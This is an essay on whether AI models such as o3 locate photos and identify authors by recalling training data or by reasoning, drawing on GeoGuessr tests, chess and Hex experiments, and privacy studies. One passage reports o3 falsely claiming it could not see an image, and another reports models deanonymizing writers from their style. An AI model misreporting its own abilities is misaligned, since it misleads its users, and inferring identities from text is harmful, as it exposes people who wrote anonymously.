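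Much of what Rainbolt explains about his method is knowledge, though. He has learned the bollards, utility poles and road markings of many countries, and even which Street View car covered which region on which day. A feat can look like magic to anyone who hasn't learned the same things. A chimp can't foresee a helicopter, but neither could the cleverest human of ten thousand years ago, who lacked metallurgy and engines, not intelligence. Alexander's astonishment is evidence that o3 has knowledge or abilities most people lack, but it doesn't show how much of the difference is intelligence.

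### Zooming in, and false coordinates

o3 can also collect more evidence while it works. Willison (2025), in *Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*, gave it a photo from a bar near his home in El Granada, California, which showed a house, a picket fence and some hills. o3 began by stating that it couldn't see images. Then it spent almost seven minutes writing small programs to crop and enlarge parts of the picture, including a license plate that it took to be Californian. Its first guess was Cambria, about 320 kilometers away, and its second was the area around El Granada.

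Willison thought enlarging the plate probably helped, since the model seems to take in images at low resolution. But he found 25 crops of one photo "a little performative", and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet also gave him impressive results without being able to zoom. He later discovered that o3 had access to his rough location, which weakens the El Granada result. However, o3 also gave convincing answers for photos he took in Madagascar and Buenos Aires.

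Sam Patterson, a GeoGuessr player ranked just below the game's top division, played five rounds against o3 and put false GPS coordinates in the image files to test whether it relied on metadata. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, o3 named all five countries correctly and twice guessed within a few hundred meters of the location. Willison, in *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, adds that o3 made the better guess in only two rounds, but those guesses were close enough to give it the higher total score.

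In one round, the false coordinates pointed to a suburb of Bangkok. o3 replied that this was "obviously nowhere near the Andean coffee-zone scene in the photo" and suggested that someone had faked the metadata or that the camera had stored an old position. PlaNet would also have ignored the coordinates, but only because it does not receive them as input. o3's reasoning was modest, but it is hard to describe as a lookup, because o3 compared the coordinates with the picture, found a conflict, relied on the picture and proposed two explanations for the error.

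However, it shows how o3 handled the coordinates, not how the model recognized an Andean coffee zone, which it may have done at a glance. The match is weak evidence of exceptional skill. Alexander tried the same pictures and often came within 15 to 80 kilometers without any training, because about half included place names, one on a sign welcoming visitors to Puerto Parra. A few other people beat o3's score. o3 also searched the web in two rounds, and in the Austrian one it had found a website address that named the town. Patterson noticed that it cropped images needlessly and got distracted by advertisements. Still, he judged most of its remarks about signs and road lines accurate, and thought its guesses seemed to follow from them.

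### Piper's prompt

Whenever o3 got a photo wrong, Piper asked how it could have avoided the error and added the answer to her prompt. The result is a procedure for careful inference. o3 must first list up to ten observations without interpreting them, then draw up exactly five candidates, with the first and last at least 160 kilometers apart. It must state what would disprove its leading guess and check for features that should be visible there but are missing. Before it answers, it has to argue for a neighboring city, because its first guesses are "sticky".

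Piper said that the prompt improved o3's performance significantly. If she was right, that would be good evidence for test-time reasoning, because the weights are the same with and without the prompt. A year later, Goedecke, in *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work*, tested her claim on 200 photos from public collections. o3's median error was 83.2 kilometers with a plain prompt and 102.3 kilometers with Piper's.

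| Prompt | Median error | Within 25 km | Within 100 km | Within 500 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 83.2 km | 58 of 200 | 109 of 200 | 176 of 200 |
| Piper's | 102.3 km | 59 of 200 | 99 of 200 | 172 of 200 |

These differences are too small to prove that the prompt does harm, but a large benefit would have been visible. Goedecke points out that a model will readily make up an explanation for its mistakes, so advice collected this way may have little to do with the real cause. An elaborate prompt can also seem responsible for good results when the model was already good at the task.

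The result is consistent with o3 doing useful reasoning. It may already take similar steps when someone simply asks where a photo was taken, and the long prompt made it think only about a second longer on average. Testing how much thinking helps requires varying the amount of thinking directly, as experiments on reasoning effort do.

Goedecke's other result is harder to explain if o3's success came from general intelligence. Two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, had median errors of 163.3 and 156.5 kilometers on the same photos, nearly twice o3's. Whatever made o3 good at locating photos had not carried over to them. Some of the photos may have been in the models' training data, but Goedecke argues that the models would have scored better if they had learned the locations.

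### Latitude from a shadow

Reasoning should be easiest to recognize where the answer follows from a calculation. In *How Does o3 Guess Latitude From Photos?*, Wagen (2025) noticed that o3 could nearly always estimate latitude to within a few degrees. Its ranges for three photos were 40–45° north, 25–28° north and 34–36° south, and all three contained the correct latitude. Wagen used only screenshots, so o3 couldn't have read the photos' metadata.

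Wagen explains this with the length of shadows. The height of the sun above the horizon, or solar elevation, follows from the height of an object and the length of its shadow:

solar elevation = arctan(height ÷ shadow length)

At noon in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics, latitude then follows from the elevation and the date:

latitude ≈ 90° − solar elevation + solar declination

The solar declination is the latitude where the sun passes directly overhead on a given date. It is 0° at the equinoxes, 23.4° at midsummer and −23.4° at midwinter.

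If a post casts a shadow as long as the post is high, the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. The latitude is then 45 degrees at an equinox, about 68 at midsummer and about 22 at midwinter. Wagen compares this range to the difference between Iceland and Cuba. At 111 kilometers per degree, the same shadow fits places some 5,200 kilometers apart unless the model can identify the season, which it might infer from the trees or from people's clothes.

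Small measurement errors also matter. If the shadow is really 10% longer than the post, the elevation falls to about 42 degrees and the estimate moves by almost 3 degrees, or about 300 kilometers.

The time of day introduces a larger uncertainty. The full equation includes the hour angle, which is zero at noon and changes by 15 degrees an hour:

sin(elevation) = sin(latitude) × sin(declination) + cos(latitude) × cos(declination) × cos(hour angle)

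Wagen estimates that ignoring the time produces an error of 7 to 10 degrees three hours from noon, but the equation shows that the error can be much larger. At an equinox the declination is zero, so the first term vanishes. With an elevation of 45 degrees and an hour angle of 45 degrees, the cosine of the latitude has to be 1, which puts the post on the equator. This matches the sun's path there on an equinox, when it rises at about six and climbs 15 degrees an hour, reaching 45 degrees by about nine. The noon formula would have put the same post at 45 degrees north or south, an error of 45 degrees.

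A player with a compass can correct for this using the direction of the shadow. Wagen assumes a compass, which the rules of GeoGuessr allow, but an ordinary snapshot doesn't come with one. Shadows can't explain o3's answer on Piper's beach photo either, since o3 described the sky there as an even gray.

Wagen tried the method on another picture. Using a car in the picture, Wagen estimated that shadows were half as long as objects were high, which gives a latitude of 27 degrees at an equinox. Subtracting 5 degrees for the time of day gave 22 degrees north, plus or minus 23. o3 estimated 12 to 15 degrees north, and the photo came from Phnom Penh, at 11.5 degrees north. Wagen concluded that o3 understood the material better and could do the math properly.

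o3 may have calculated the latitude from shadows, but the example fits at least as well with o3 recognizing the place first and then describing a calculation that led to it. A model that recognizes a street in Cambodia can give its approximate latitude without using shadows. Wagen's account of the method came from conversations with an AI model, and Piper's prompt, which Wagen was using, already contained the formula for latitude at noon. Someone could test the two explanations by editing a photo to lengthen only its shadows. If o3 measures them, its latitude estimate should change by the amount the formula predicts.

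### Inferences from text

The argument that language models do more than recall began well before o3. In October 2023, most research on AI and privacy dealt with memorization, where a model repeats personal data from its training text. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) argued that this research missed a different danger, which is that a model can infer things about anyone whose writing it is given, even if it was never trained on data about that person.

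In one example, a commenter complains of always getting stuck at a nasty intersection on their commute, "waiting for a hook turn". The comment names no place, but GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers commonly make hook turns.

"Beyond Memorization" tested nine language models on 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments. Researchers had labeled each profile by hand with up to eight attributes, including age, sex, income and location. GPT-4's first answer matched the label 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three did so 95.2% of the time. The researchers could see which forum each comment came from and search the web, while GPT-4 saw only the text. In 51 cases, the researchers had needed the forum's name to infer an attribute, and GPT-4 got many of these right without it.

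Staab and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4 had memorized the comments and found no memorization beyond a few common web addresses and quotations. So the inferences went beyond memorization in the sense that mattered for privacy, but not necessarily beyond stored knowledge. GPT-4 can only connect hook turns with Melbourne if it has learned that people there make them.

The researchers' difficulty ratings, from 1 to 5 for each label, offer a rough way to tell reasoning from stored knowledge. Items at level 4 often required looking something up, such as where people sell a certain local drink, but less reasoning than items at level 3. On the five attributes for which the researchers give figures by level, GPT-4 scored 84.2% at level 4 and 77.9% at level 3, even though people found the level 4 items harder. That suggests that its advantage over people came more from stored knowledge than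 from reasoning, although only 66 of the 1,184 labels were at level 4.

The researchers also ran the comments through a commercial tool that removes names, places, dates and similar details. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%. Across the five attributes, accuracy fell by 31.6 percentage points at level 4, but by 13.6 at level 3. Removing a name prevents a lookup but does less damage to an inference from several indirect clues, and GPT-4 could evidently make many such inferences.

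In The Argument, Piper reports that Claude Opus 4.7 went beyond inferring attributes and identified her from her high school writing and from writing in genres in which she has never published. A mapping from style to author could do this only if it picked up habits that persist across decades and genres. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that Claude also identified the journalist Tom Chivers from a passage of his own. But the passage came from a 2019 book that Claude may have read in training, and Claude couldn't identify people who had published nothing under their real names.

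### How little data could be enough?

All these tests used models already trained on a large part of the internet. Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument is about what an ideal reasoner could do with almost no data. In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, the average IQ is 140, and one day stars begin to change brightness in a pattern. Over six weeks, the pattern provides about 4.2 million bits, which form a picture. People study it for ten years before the next one arrives. From a few such pictures, they work out the physics of the universe the pictures came from, and they later use this knowledge to outwit its inhabitants.

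Yudkowsky argues that even these people use their data inefficiently. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple on a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

His standard is Solomonoff induction, an ideal procedure that considers every hypothesis a computer could run, gives simpler ones more weight and updates them all by Bayes' rule. In the usual version, each extra bit in a hypothesis's description halves its starting weight, so a theory that takes 1,000 bits more than its rival needs 1,000 bits of evidence in its favor to become equally probable. The laws of physics are short and a video contains millions of bits, so the data look more than sufficient.

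In *Einstein's Speed*, also from 2008, Yudkowsky gives a real case. Einstein had almost no observations that needed general relativity to explain them. The exception was a small anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which, as far as Yudkowsky knows, Einstein used only to check his answer. Einstein started from the idea that nobody in a closed room should be able to tell whether the room is accelerating or the rest of the universe is accelerating the other way. He then looked for the simplest theory with that property that also fitted the known laws.

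On this account, Einstein learned from other laws what physical laws tend to be like, and used that to predict the next one. Yudkowsky stresses that this is still induction from data. He also warns that we remember the people whose armchair reasoning succeeded and forget many who failed, and he advises anyone with a choice to gather all the evidence they can.

titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, replied to the claim about the apple. The first few frames would indeed teach a superintelligence a lot. It could see that patches of color move together, infer solid objects in three dimensions and notice that the apple accelerates. After that, each frame adds less, and frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

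The larger problem is that too many theories predict the same frames. The ground might push or pull on everything with a constant force, or an invisible property like electric charge might draw apples downward. To reach Newton's explanation, the superintelligence would have to suppose that an unseen object, about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything on the screen, lies below the picture. A preference for simple theories would make it less likely to suppose this.

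Newton's law of gravitation would be even harder to infer from a video of two falling apples. Under the law, the apples attract each other, but when they are half a meter apart the force is less than three trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. On video they fall side by side without approaching each other, which looks like evidence against the law. To measure such a force in the eighteenth century, Henry Cavendish had to build special equipment, with a 160-kilogram ball and a cage to keep out the wind.

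General relativity would be even harder to infer from the video. Its prediction for Mercury's orbit differs from Newton's by about a hundredth of a degree per century, and the difference for an apple is far smaller. The likelihood ratio between the two theories is therefore close to 1, however many millions of bits the video contains. titotal also reveals that the apple and the grass in the essay's pictures were computer graphics, made by programs that contained no law of gravitation.

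Part of the disagreement is about what Yudkowsky claimed. titotal takes him to mean that the superintelligence would give general relativity a decent probability. Yudkowsky wrote only that the theory would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration", and a mind that lists every simple theory would include it. But a long list that contains the right theory is of little use to anyone who has to act on it. titotal's objection holds against the stronger claim about probability, and Yudkowsky's weaker claim gives little reason to expect a superintelligence to know things without the right observations.

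One of titotal's rival explanations is that the camera is on a spaceship accelerating at a constant rate, where an apple would fall in the same way. Einstein started from the same ambiguity. He could build a theory on it because he knew two things that three frames of a falling apple don't contain: Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, and the experimental finding that an object's resistance to being pushed always matches its weight.

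## The case that the two cannot be cleanly separated

People who reject the choice between stored knowledge and reasoning argue that a model can do the computation for the same inference either in training or while thinking, and that the more it does in training, the less it has left to do when a question arrives. Similarly, Einstein could look up Maxwell's equations because Maxwell had derived them decades earlier, which took a great deal of reasoning. In the brown river example, o3 had learned about the dams in training and only had to work out what they implied for 2008.

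### Trading training for search

If this is right, it should be possible to measure how much of one kind of computation can replace a given amount of the other. Jones (2021) did this for the board game Hex in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins.

Jones used AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns a game entirely by playing against itself. A neural network suggests moves, and a tree search explores where they might lead. The search finds better moves than the network does alone, and training the network on the resulting games improves the next search. Much of what the weights store therefore comes from earlier searches.

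Jones trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved copies at many stages of training. Then Jones varied how much each copy could search during play, from a single position to 512. On the 9×9 board, an agent with ten times the training computation could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search. Since 15 is about 10 to the power of 1.18, the relationship at a fixed level of play is roughly:

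search needed ∝ 1 ÷ (training computation)^1.18

An agent with 100 times the training would need about 1/225 of the search. This trade ends when the search is down to one position. Extra search also can't replace training indefinitely, because it improved each copy along an S-shaped curve that eventually flattened out.

Jones had expected search during play to need much less compute than training, and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. Jones explains that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play across all of them. Whether more training saves compute overall then depends on how often the agent will play. Suppose training takes T units of compute and search takes s per move. Ten times the training takes an extra 9T and saves 14/15 of s on each move, so it reduces total compute after about 9.6 × T/s moves. *From Approximation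 to Emergence* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI models in general. A developer who expects billions of questions should put more compute into training, but for a few very valuable questions, it may make sense to use a lot of compute on each one.

Language models allow similar trades. *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (2026) cites 2024 work by Snell and colleagues in which a smaller model that used its thinking well could beat one 14 times its size on math problems. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) argues that developers should plan a model's training together with how it will be used, because training a model to do well in one attempt doesn't necessarily prepare it to make good use of many.

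Hex is an especially favorable case, though, because its rules determine which moves win, so a computer with unlimited time could play perfectly without any training. Geolocation also requires facts that can't be derived from rules, such as which countries use which bollards. Thinking can therefore replace the part of geolocation training that works out consequences, but not the part that collects facts.

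### Chess without looking ahead

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, moved nearly all the computation into training. They took 10 million games from Lichess, an online chess site, and had the engine Stockfish 16 judge every legal move in every position by searching through possible continuations for a twentieth of a second per move. The resulting 15.3 billion judgments would have taken about 24 years to make one after another.

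The researchers then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these judgments. The network is a transformer, the design behind most language models. During a game, it estimates the chance of winning after each legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate, without exploring how the opponent might reply.

A chess-playing neural network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles and reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so memorized positions can't explain the result. The network must have learned to approximate what the chess engine Stockfish would conclude by searching.

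The approximation was imperfect. Against other programs on Lichess, the network was rated only 2299, compared with 2713 for the version of Stockfish used to train it. Under the usual rating formula, a player with that advantage would score about 92% of the points. The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning, because it rated many moves as equally good and its play didn't follow a consistent plan. When its top five moves all seemed almost certain to win, the researchers used Stockfish to check those moves and choose among them, so the system still used a little search.

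Search also helped networks that were already strong. In a tournament among the programs, AlphaZero's rating rose from 1992 to 2470 when it could run 400 simulations per move instead of relying on its network's evaluation of each position. The rating of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on the same approach, rose from 2418 to 2858.

A network without a search program may still do some searching. Ruoss and colleagues tested smaller networks that had the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers. Those with 2 layers solved 54.7% of puzzles, and those with 16 solved 81.3%. They suggest that a deeper network may carry out more steps of a search-like calculation as information passes through its layers. If so, even an answer from a single pass could involve some thinking at the time of the question.

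### A city that no document names

Stockfish gave the chess network its conclusions, but in *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues tested whether a model could reach a conclusion in training that nobody had given it. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, training the finished model further on a small, specialized dataset. Each example gave the distance or direction between two places, at least one of which had only a code name. In one example, "City 50337" was 16,900 kilometers from Sydney.

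The researchers hid five cities, including Paris and Lagos, and used about 5,000 examples for each. They used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometers from the hidden ones and added random errors of up to 200 kilometers to the distances. Someone with a globe could locate a hidden city by drawing a circle around each known city at the stated distance. Two circles usually cross at two points, and a third shows which point is right. But no single example contained enough information to do this.

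After training GPT-3.5, the researchers asked it which city each code name stood for. The prompt contained no distances, and the model couldn't write out any reasoning. It named the right city 56% of the time on average. It could also use what it had inferred. When asked to choose between five foods, one commonly eaten in the hidden city and four from nearby countries, it gave the right one a probability of 57%.

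The researchers also tried putting up to 200 of the examples directly into the prompt of a model without the extra training. It did no better than their baseline. They concluded that the fine-tuned models had probably inferred the cities during training, rather than recalling the distances and working out the answer when asked. However, the model with examples in its prompt couldn't use a chain of thought either, so the comparison doesn't show that training is better than careful reasoning.

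In another experiment, each training example reported one flip of a coin. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish, with 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. When asked, all the fine-tuned models favored 80%, but those trained on the 80% coin favored it more strongly. From the models' probabilities alone, the researchers could tell which coin a model had seen in 22 of 24 cases. The models had combined evidence from many examples, even though they were bad at stating the result.

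GPT-3.5 had in a sense remembered that City 50337 was Paris, but no training document contained that fact, and what the model had stored was the result of an inference. An observer who didn't know about the training data would probably say that it had just remembered the answer. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a similar finding, in which models fine-tuned on examples of insecure code could report that the code they wrote was insecure.

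This ability has limits. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even when the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. Its prior for the more famous city outweighed the evidence, so the researchers used only large, well-known cities in the main experiment. They also thought it unlikely that the models of the time could make the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety.

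### Chess masters and GeoGuessr champions

Human experts also turn reasoning into something closer to memory. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed chess positions to a master, a weaker but experienced player and a beginner for five seconds each, then asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. For positions from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the experienced player 8 and the beginner 4. With randomly arranged pieces, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three did worse than the beginner had with real positions.

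The master recognized four of nine further positions but recalled them hardly better than the other five (83% of pieces against 79%), so this wasn't just memory of famous games. Chase and Simon argued that masters recall positions well because they see familiar groups of four or five pieces as single units. They cite de Groot's earlier finding that masters consider better moves than weaker players do, but not more of them. Their paper describes a process very close to amortized inference, in which years of practice replace "slow, conscious deductive reasoning" with fast perception.

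Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, found that a top grandmaster's rating was only slightly lower in games against about half a dozen strong opponents at once, which left little time to look ahead. Their study and Chase and Simon's each depend on a single top player, though Chase and Simon's results closely matched de Groot's.

GeoGuessr champions combine recognition and reasoning in a way that is easier to follow. Georgia Tech (2026) describes how Radu Casapu, the 2025 world champion, worked out where a photo of a road was taken. A white house with a red roof suggested Spain or Portugal. Trees that looked like eucalyptus narrowed this to northern Portugal or the Spanish region of Galicia. The signposts were flat and wide, which is common in Spain but not in Portugal, so Casapu correctly chose Galicia. Casapu had to know all three associations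 beforehand, but none was enough without the others.

For *GeoRC*, Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026) collected 800 such explanations from Casapu and two other top players. The players most often cited infrastructure, such as poles and bollards, followed by vegetation and architecture. They also used the appearance of the Street View car and the quality of its camera. The players named the right country 90% to 97% of the time, and the best AI model in the study did so 91% of the time.

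Sam Patterson, who played against o3, memorizes such cues with a flashcard deck of hundreds of entries, according to Willison (2025). Players also learn which generation of Google camera covered each country. Inquirer's *Where am I?* adds that the camera sits lower on Google's cars in Sri Lanka and Japan. This camera knowledge wouldn't help with a holiday snapshot, so human experts, too, rely partly on habits that suit the images they trained on. They also can't always explain their guesses. Astral Codex Ten reports that Trevor Rainbolt said he could "never explain" how he got one of his.

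### If everything is a mixture

A critic can object that this view predicts nothing. If every answer mixes stored knowledge and reasoning, someone can explain any success or failure afterwards by adjusting the proportions.

That would be a serious problem if nobody could measure the proportions. But the more a system relies on a learned mapping, the more its performance should drop on unfamiliar cases and the less extra thinking should help. Anyone who calls a task a mixture can therefore predict both effects before the test.

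In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) measured the decline. They trained a chess network similar to Ruoss and colleagues', but removed from the training data every position with features that can arise only when a pawn reaches the far side and becomes another piece, such as three white queens. They then tested the network on the kinds of positions they had removed and on stranger ones.

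| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 56.3% |
| Extra pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Up to 15 knights and 4 rooks against a lone king | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network had learned the rules in a way that carried over to boards unlike any it had seen, but its judgment of good moves carried over much less well. The failure in the last row may be smaller than it looks, because a player with that many pieces can often win in several ways. On puzzles that also had features missing from the training data, the network chose Stockfish's move 67.7% of the time, slightly below its 70.5% on ordinary puzzles.

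The researchers also entered the network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, all of which search. It came third of six in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, it came last against versions of a related engine built for chess variants. But on Lichess it played both people and programs, and its rating was about the same in Chess960 as in ordinary chess. The researchers suspect that human players also lose the benefit of familiar patterns and memorized openings in Chess960, while a search program works the same way in both games.

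*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) studies models that judge their own partial solutions. Judging each one three times instead of once improved accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points. More repetition averages out random errors but leaves systematic ones. For example, a model that wrongly associates a type of pole with Brazil won't correct itself by looking at the same pole a hundred times.

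*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyzes a simplified mathematical model of a system that generates several answers and keeps the one that scores best. In this model, generating more answers was a better use of computation than more training when the scoring was reliable and the task was fairly easy, but the advantage shrank as the task got harder. So even if training and thinking do the same kind of work, thinking may be a poor substitute for training on the hardest questions.

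There is also evidence that models with more knowledge are not always better at investigating. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let 23 models turn and move around in Street View scenes. Some tasks mainly required knowledge, such as giving the coordinates of the starting point. Others required the model to find something out of sight, such as the name of a shop around the corner. Performance on the two kinds of task was only weakly related. GPT-5.4 came third on one set of coordinate tasks but tied for 18th at finding objects. Some of this difference may reflect how readily the models commit to an answer, because a model that declined to guess or ran out of steps scored zero.

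## Does accuracy follow the amount of training data?

If models mostly apply stored knowledge, their accuracy should fall as the number of training examples about a place or author falls, and approach zero for authors absent from the training data. Accuracy should fall more slowly if models mostly reason, because a model could use climate and geology to work out roughly where a valley lies without having been trained on photos of it.

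Accuracy should fall somewhat with less training data whether a model reasons or recalls stored knowledge, because reasoning also depends on knowing how common each clue is in each place, and a model will have learned more of this for Paris than for Bishkek. Even a perfect reasoner would do better on popular places. Suppose two valleys look alike, one in Colorado and one in Kyrgyzstan, and people take 100 times as many photos in the first. Anyone who follows Bayes' rule will answer Colorado, and will be wrong about every photo from Kyrgyzstan. A gap between famous and obscure places is therefore stronger evidence of stored knowledge when the model fails on photos with plenty of clues.

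### Readers' photos

A commenter called Disordered Fermion ran the most thorough reader test that Astral Codex Ten collected. Fermion removed the metadata from ten personal photos and gave each one to o3 in a separate session, with Piper's long prompt.

| True location | o3's guess | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Fort Frederick State Park, Maryland | The same park | None |
| Resort on the Gulf of Papagayo, Costa Rica | The same resort, after a follow-up question | None |
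| Jerusalem | Valley of the Cross, Jerusalem, after a follow-up question | Under 1 km |
| Ford Piquette plant, Detroit | Packard Building, Detroit | 3 km |
| Gatlinburg, Tennessee | Atlanta, Georgia | 230 km |
| Spruce Knob, West Virginia | Mount Rogers, Virginia | 280 km |
| College Park, Maryland | Lansing, Michigan | 760 km |
| Six Flags, New Jersey | Southern California | 3,800 km |
| Buffalo, New York | South Wales | 5,500 km |
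| Central Illinois | Honshu, Japan | 10,500 km |

Fermion concluded that o3 did well at tourist destinations where people take a lot of pictures. Scott Alexander looked through many other readers' results and thought this was the most insightful rule of thumb.

The rule has exceptions even among these ten photos. Six Flags is an amusement park and Gatlinburg is a resort town, so visitors must photograph both often. The three largest errors were all in the United States, which probably supplies more training photos than any other country. Plenty of data about a country evidently doesn't help much when a photo shows nothing distinctive about the location.

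Other readers tried places that fewer tourists visit. One used unpublished photos of streets in Siberia. o3 recognized Russia from a flag or a Russian inscription, but without one it sometimes got even the country wrong. When it got the country right, its guess was usually thousands of kilometers off.

Another reader sent a clear landscape photo from Kyrgyzstan, with plenty of rock and vegetation to analyze. o3 guessed Colorado, and none of its other guesses were in Asia. When told to try again, it spent seven minutes and suggested Australia, Europe, New Zealand and Argentina, among others. The reader suspected that the training data might hold 100 times as many pictures of Colorado as of Kyrgyz mountains.

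A strong prior for Colorado can justify o3's first answer but not its second list, because someone reasoning from the rock and plants should at least have considered Central Asia after learning that the obvious candidates were wrong. This is only one photo, but it is the sort of failure we would expect if o3 relied on stored knowledge. In the same reader's results, o3 also made mistakes where data is plentiful, such as when it said that a park in Rome was in Barcelona.

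### YouTube and Bilibili

*Where on Earth?* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a large regional gap with a bigger set of images. Its benchmark, EarthWhere, includes frames from videos in which people work out a location step by step. The 122 frames from YouTube mostly show Europe and America, and the 188 from the Chinese site Bilibili mostly show China. When the answer is a place name, the score is the share of address levels, from country down to street, that a model gets right before its first mistake.

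The paper gives the gap as 42.7% in one passage and 47.0% in another, both meaning percentage points, because it averages different parts of the same table. Without web search, the ten models in the table averaged 61.2% on YouTube, more than three times their 18.5% on Bilibili, for a gap of 42.7 points. Adding the results of the six models that also ran with search raises the averages to 67.1% and 20.1%, a gap of 47.0 points. The first figure is the better measure of the models' stored knowledge because it excludes search.

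The gap between YouTube and Bilibili images was widest when the location had to be precise. Among images whose answer was a set of coordinates, Gemini 2.5 Pro without search placed 58.1% of the YouTube ones within a kilometer, but only 2.1% of the Bilibili ones. Within 200 kilometers, the figures were 86.0% and 53.2%, so the model often found the right part of China for the Bilibili images even though it rarely found the exact place.

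Region may not explain the whole difference. The Bilibili puzzles may be harder, since different people made the two sets of videos for different audiences. Hints could also lower the Bilibili scores if they are more common there. In the researchers' worked example, a hint reveals that the photo comes from China, so a model earns credit only for the finer levels of the address. The YouTube average for place names also rests on only about 26 images, since the published percentages imply that about 96 of the 122 had coordinates as their answer. Scores from human players who know both regions would show how much of the gap comes from difficulty.

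### How close is the nearest training photo?

Outsiders can't count how many photos of a place o3 or Gemini was trained on. Wei and colleagues could do this for DIG, the system that turns random numbers into a location, and they measured the distance from each test photo to the nearest training photo. The accuracy figures below come from the most precise version of DIG after a million training steps, a tenth as many as in its best run on Im2GPS3k.

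| Test | Training photos | Median distance to nearest training photo | Test photos with a training photo within 1 km | Correct within 1 km | Within 25 km | Within 200 km | Within 2,500 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSV-5M | 4.9 million | 4.3 km | 0.1% | 0.3% | 33.4% | 69.4% | 91.9% |
| Im2GPS3k | 4.1 million | 81 m | 86.5% | 17.3% | 41.6% | 56.2% | 86.3% |
| Im2GPS3k | 44 million | 22 m | 92.0% | 20.2% | 45.4% | 58.4% | 86.8% |
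| YFCC4k | 4.1 million | 4 m | 93.7% | 17.5% | 31.6% | 45.0% | 78.8% |
| YFCC4k | 44 million | Under 1 m | 97.2% | 30.1% | 47.5% | 58.3% | 82.9% |

Half of the test photos in Im2GPS3k were taken within 81 meters of a training photo. The test and training photos both come from Flickr, where people upload pictures of the same landmarks from the same viewpoints. OSV-5M separates its test photos from its training photos by location, so only 0.1% of its test photos were taken within a kilometer of a training photo.

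DIG's accuracy within a kilometer is 17.3% on Im2GPS3k and 0.3% on OSV-5M. The difference is smaller within 25 kilometers, and within 200 kilometers accuracy is 13 points higher on OSV-5M. A nearby training photo therefore seems to matter a great deal for finding the exact spot, but a model can find the right region without one.

The photos also differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of training data. Flickr users also upload photos of museum halls and café menus, which give fewer clues about the region than street views do. OSV-5M also barely tests performance in unfamiliar places, since 86.4% of its test photos have a training photo within 25 kilometers.

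Changing the amount of training data while keeping the test fixed is more informative. With about ten times as many training photos, accuracy on YFCC4k rose by 13 to 16 points at distance thresholds up to 200 kilometers, but by only 4 points at 2,500 kilometers. On Im2GPS3k, no gain in the table exceeded 4 points. YFCC4k comes from the same collection as both training sets, so the larger set probably added many more pictures of the places in the test. More data clearly helps, but a model needs much less of it to identify the right continent than the right street corner.

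The OSV-5M results also suggest that models can do well outside the West. North America and Europe supplied 70% of the training photos but only 39% of the test photos, yet DIG named the right country 83.4% of the time. Even if all its mistakes had been on photos from other continents, it would still have been right on about 73% of those. Africa supplied only 4% of the training photos, but that is almost 200,000. A region with a small share of the data can still have enough photos for a model to learn what its countries look like.

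### Famous places and misleading landmarks

Tourist sites are well covered in training data and tend to look unlike anywhere else, and the effects of these two advantages are hard to separate. Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence about both in *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models*. They fitted a linear formula to predict a photo's latitude and longitude from the internal numbers that networks compute for it. To limit the influence of heavily photographed cities, they used at most five images per area from each of their two sources.

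For the best models, the formula explained up to 80% of the variation in location for both landmarks and ordinary streets. Close-ups of objects and pictures of food were the hardest. The researchers suggest that the landmarks may have appeared in the models' pretraining data. This explanation fits the streets less well because most of them are not famous, so the amount of information in a picture must matter too.

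The kind of training mattered more than its scale. MetaCLIP, a 600-million-parameter network that learned from images paired with text, did better than a 7-billion-parameter network that learned from images alone, although both used the same dataset. Captions help a model connect the look of a coast, which it can learn from images alone, with the coast's name.

Familiarity can also mislead. In one example from Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HoloGeo*, existing models see a structure like the Eiffel Tower and neglect other cues showing that the photo is from Las Vegas. In another, a statue of the Loch Ness Monster stands in Newport, in the United States. They call this landmark bias and measure it by covering up the landmark. Their first measure is:

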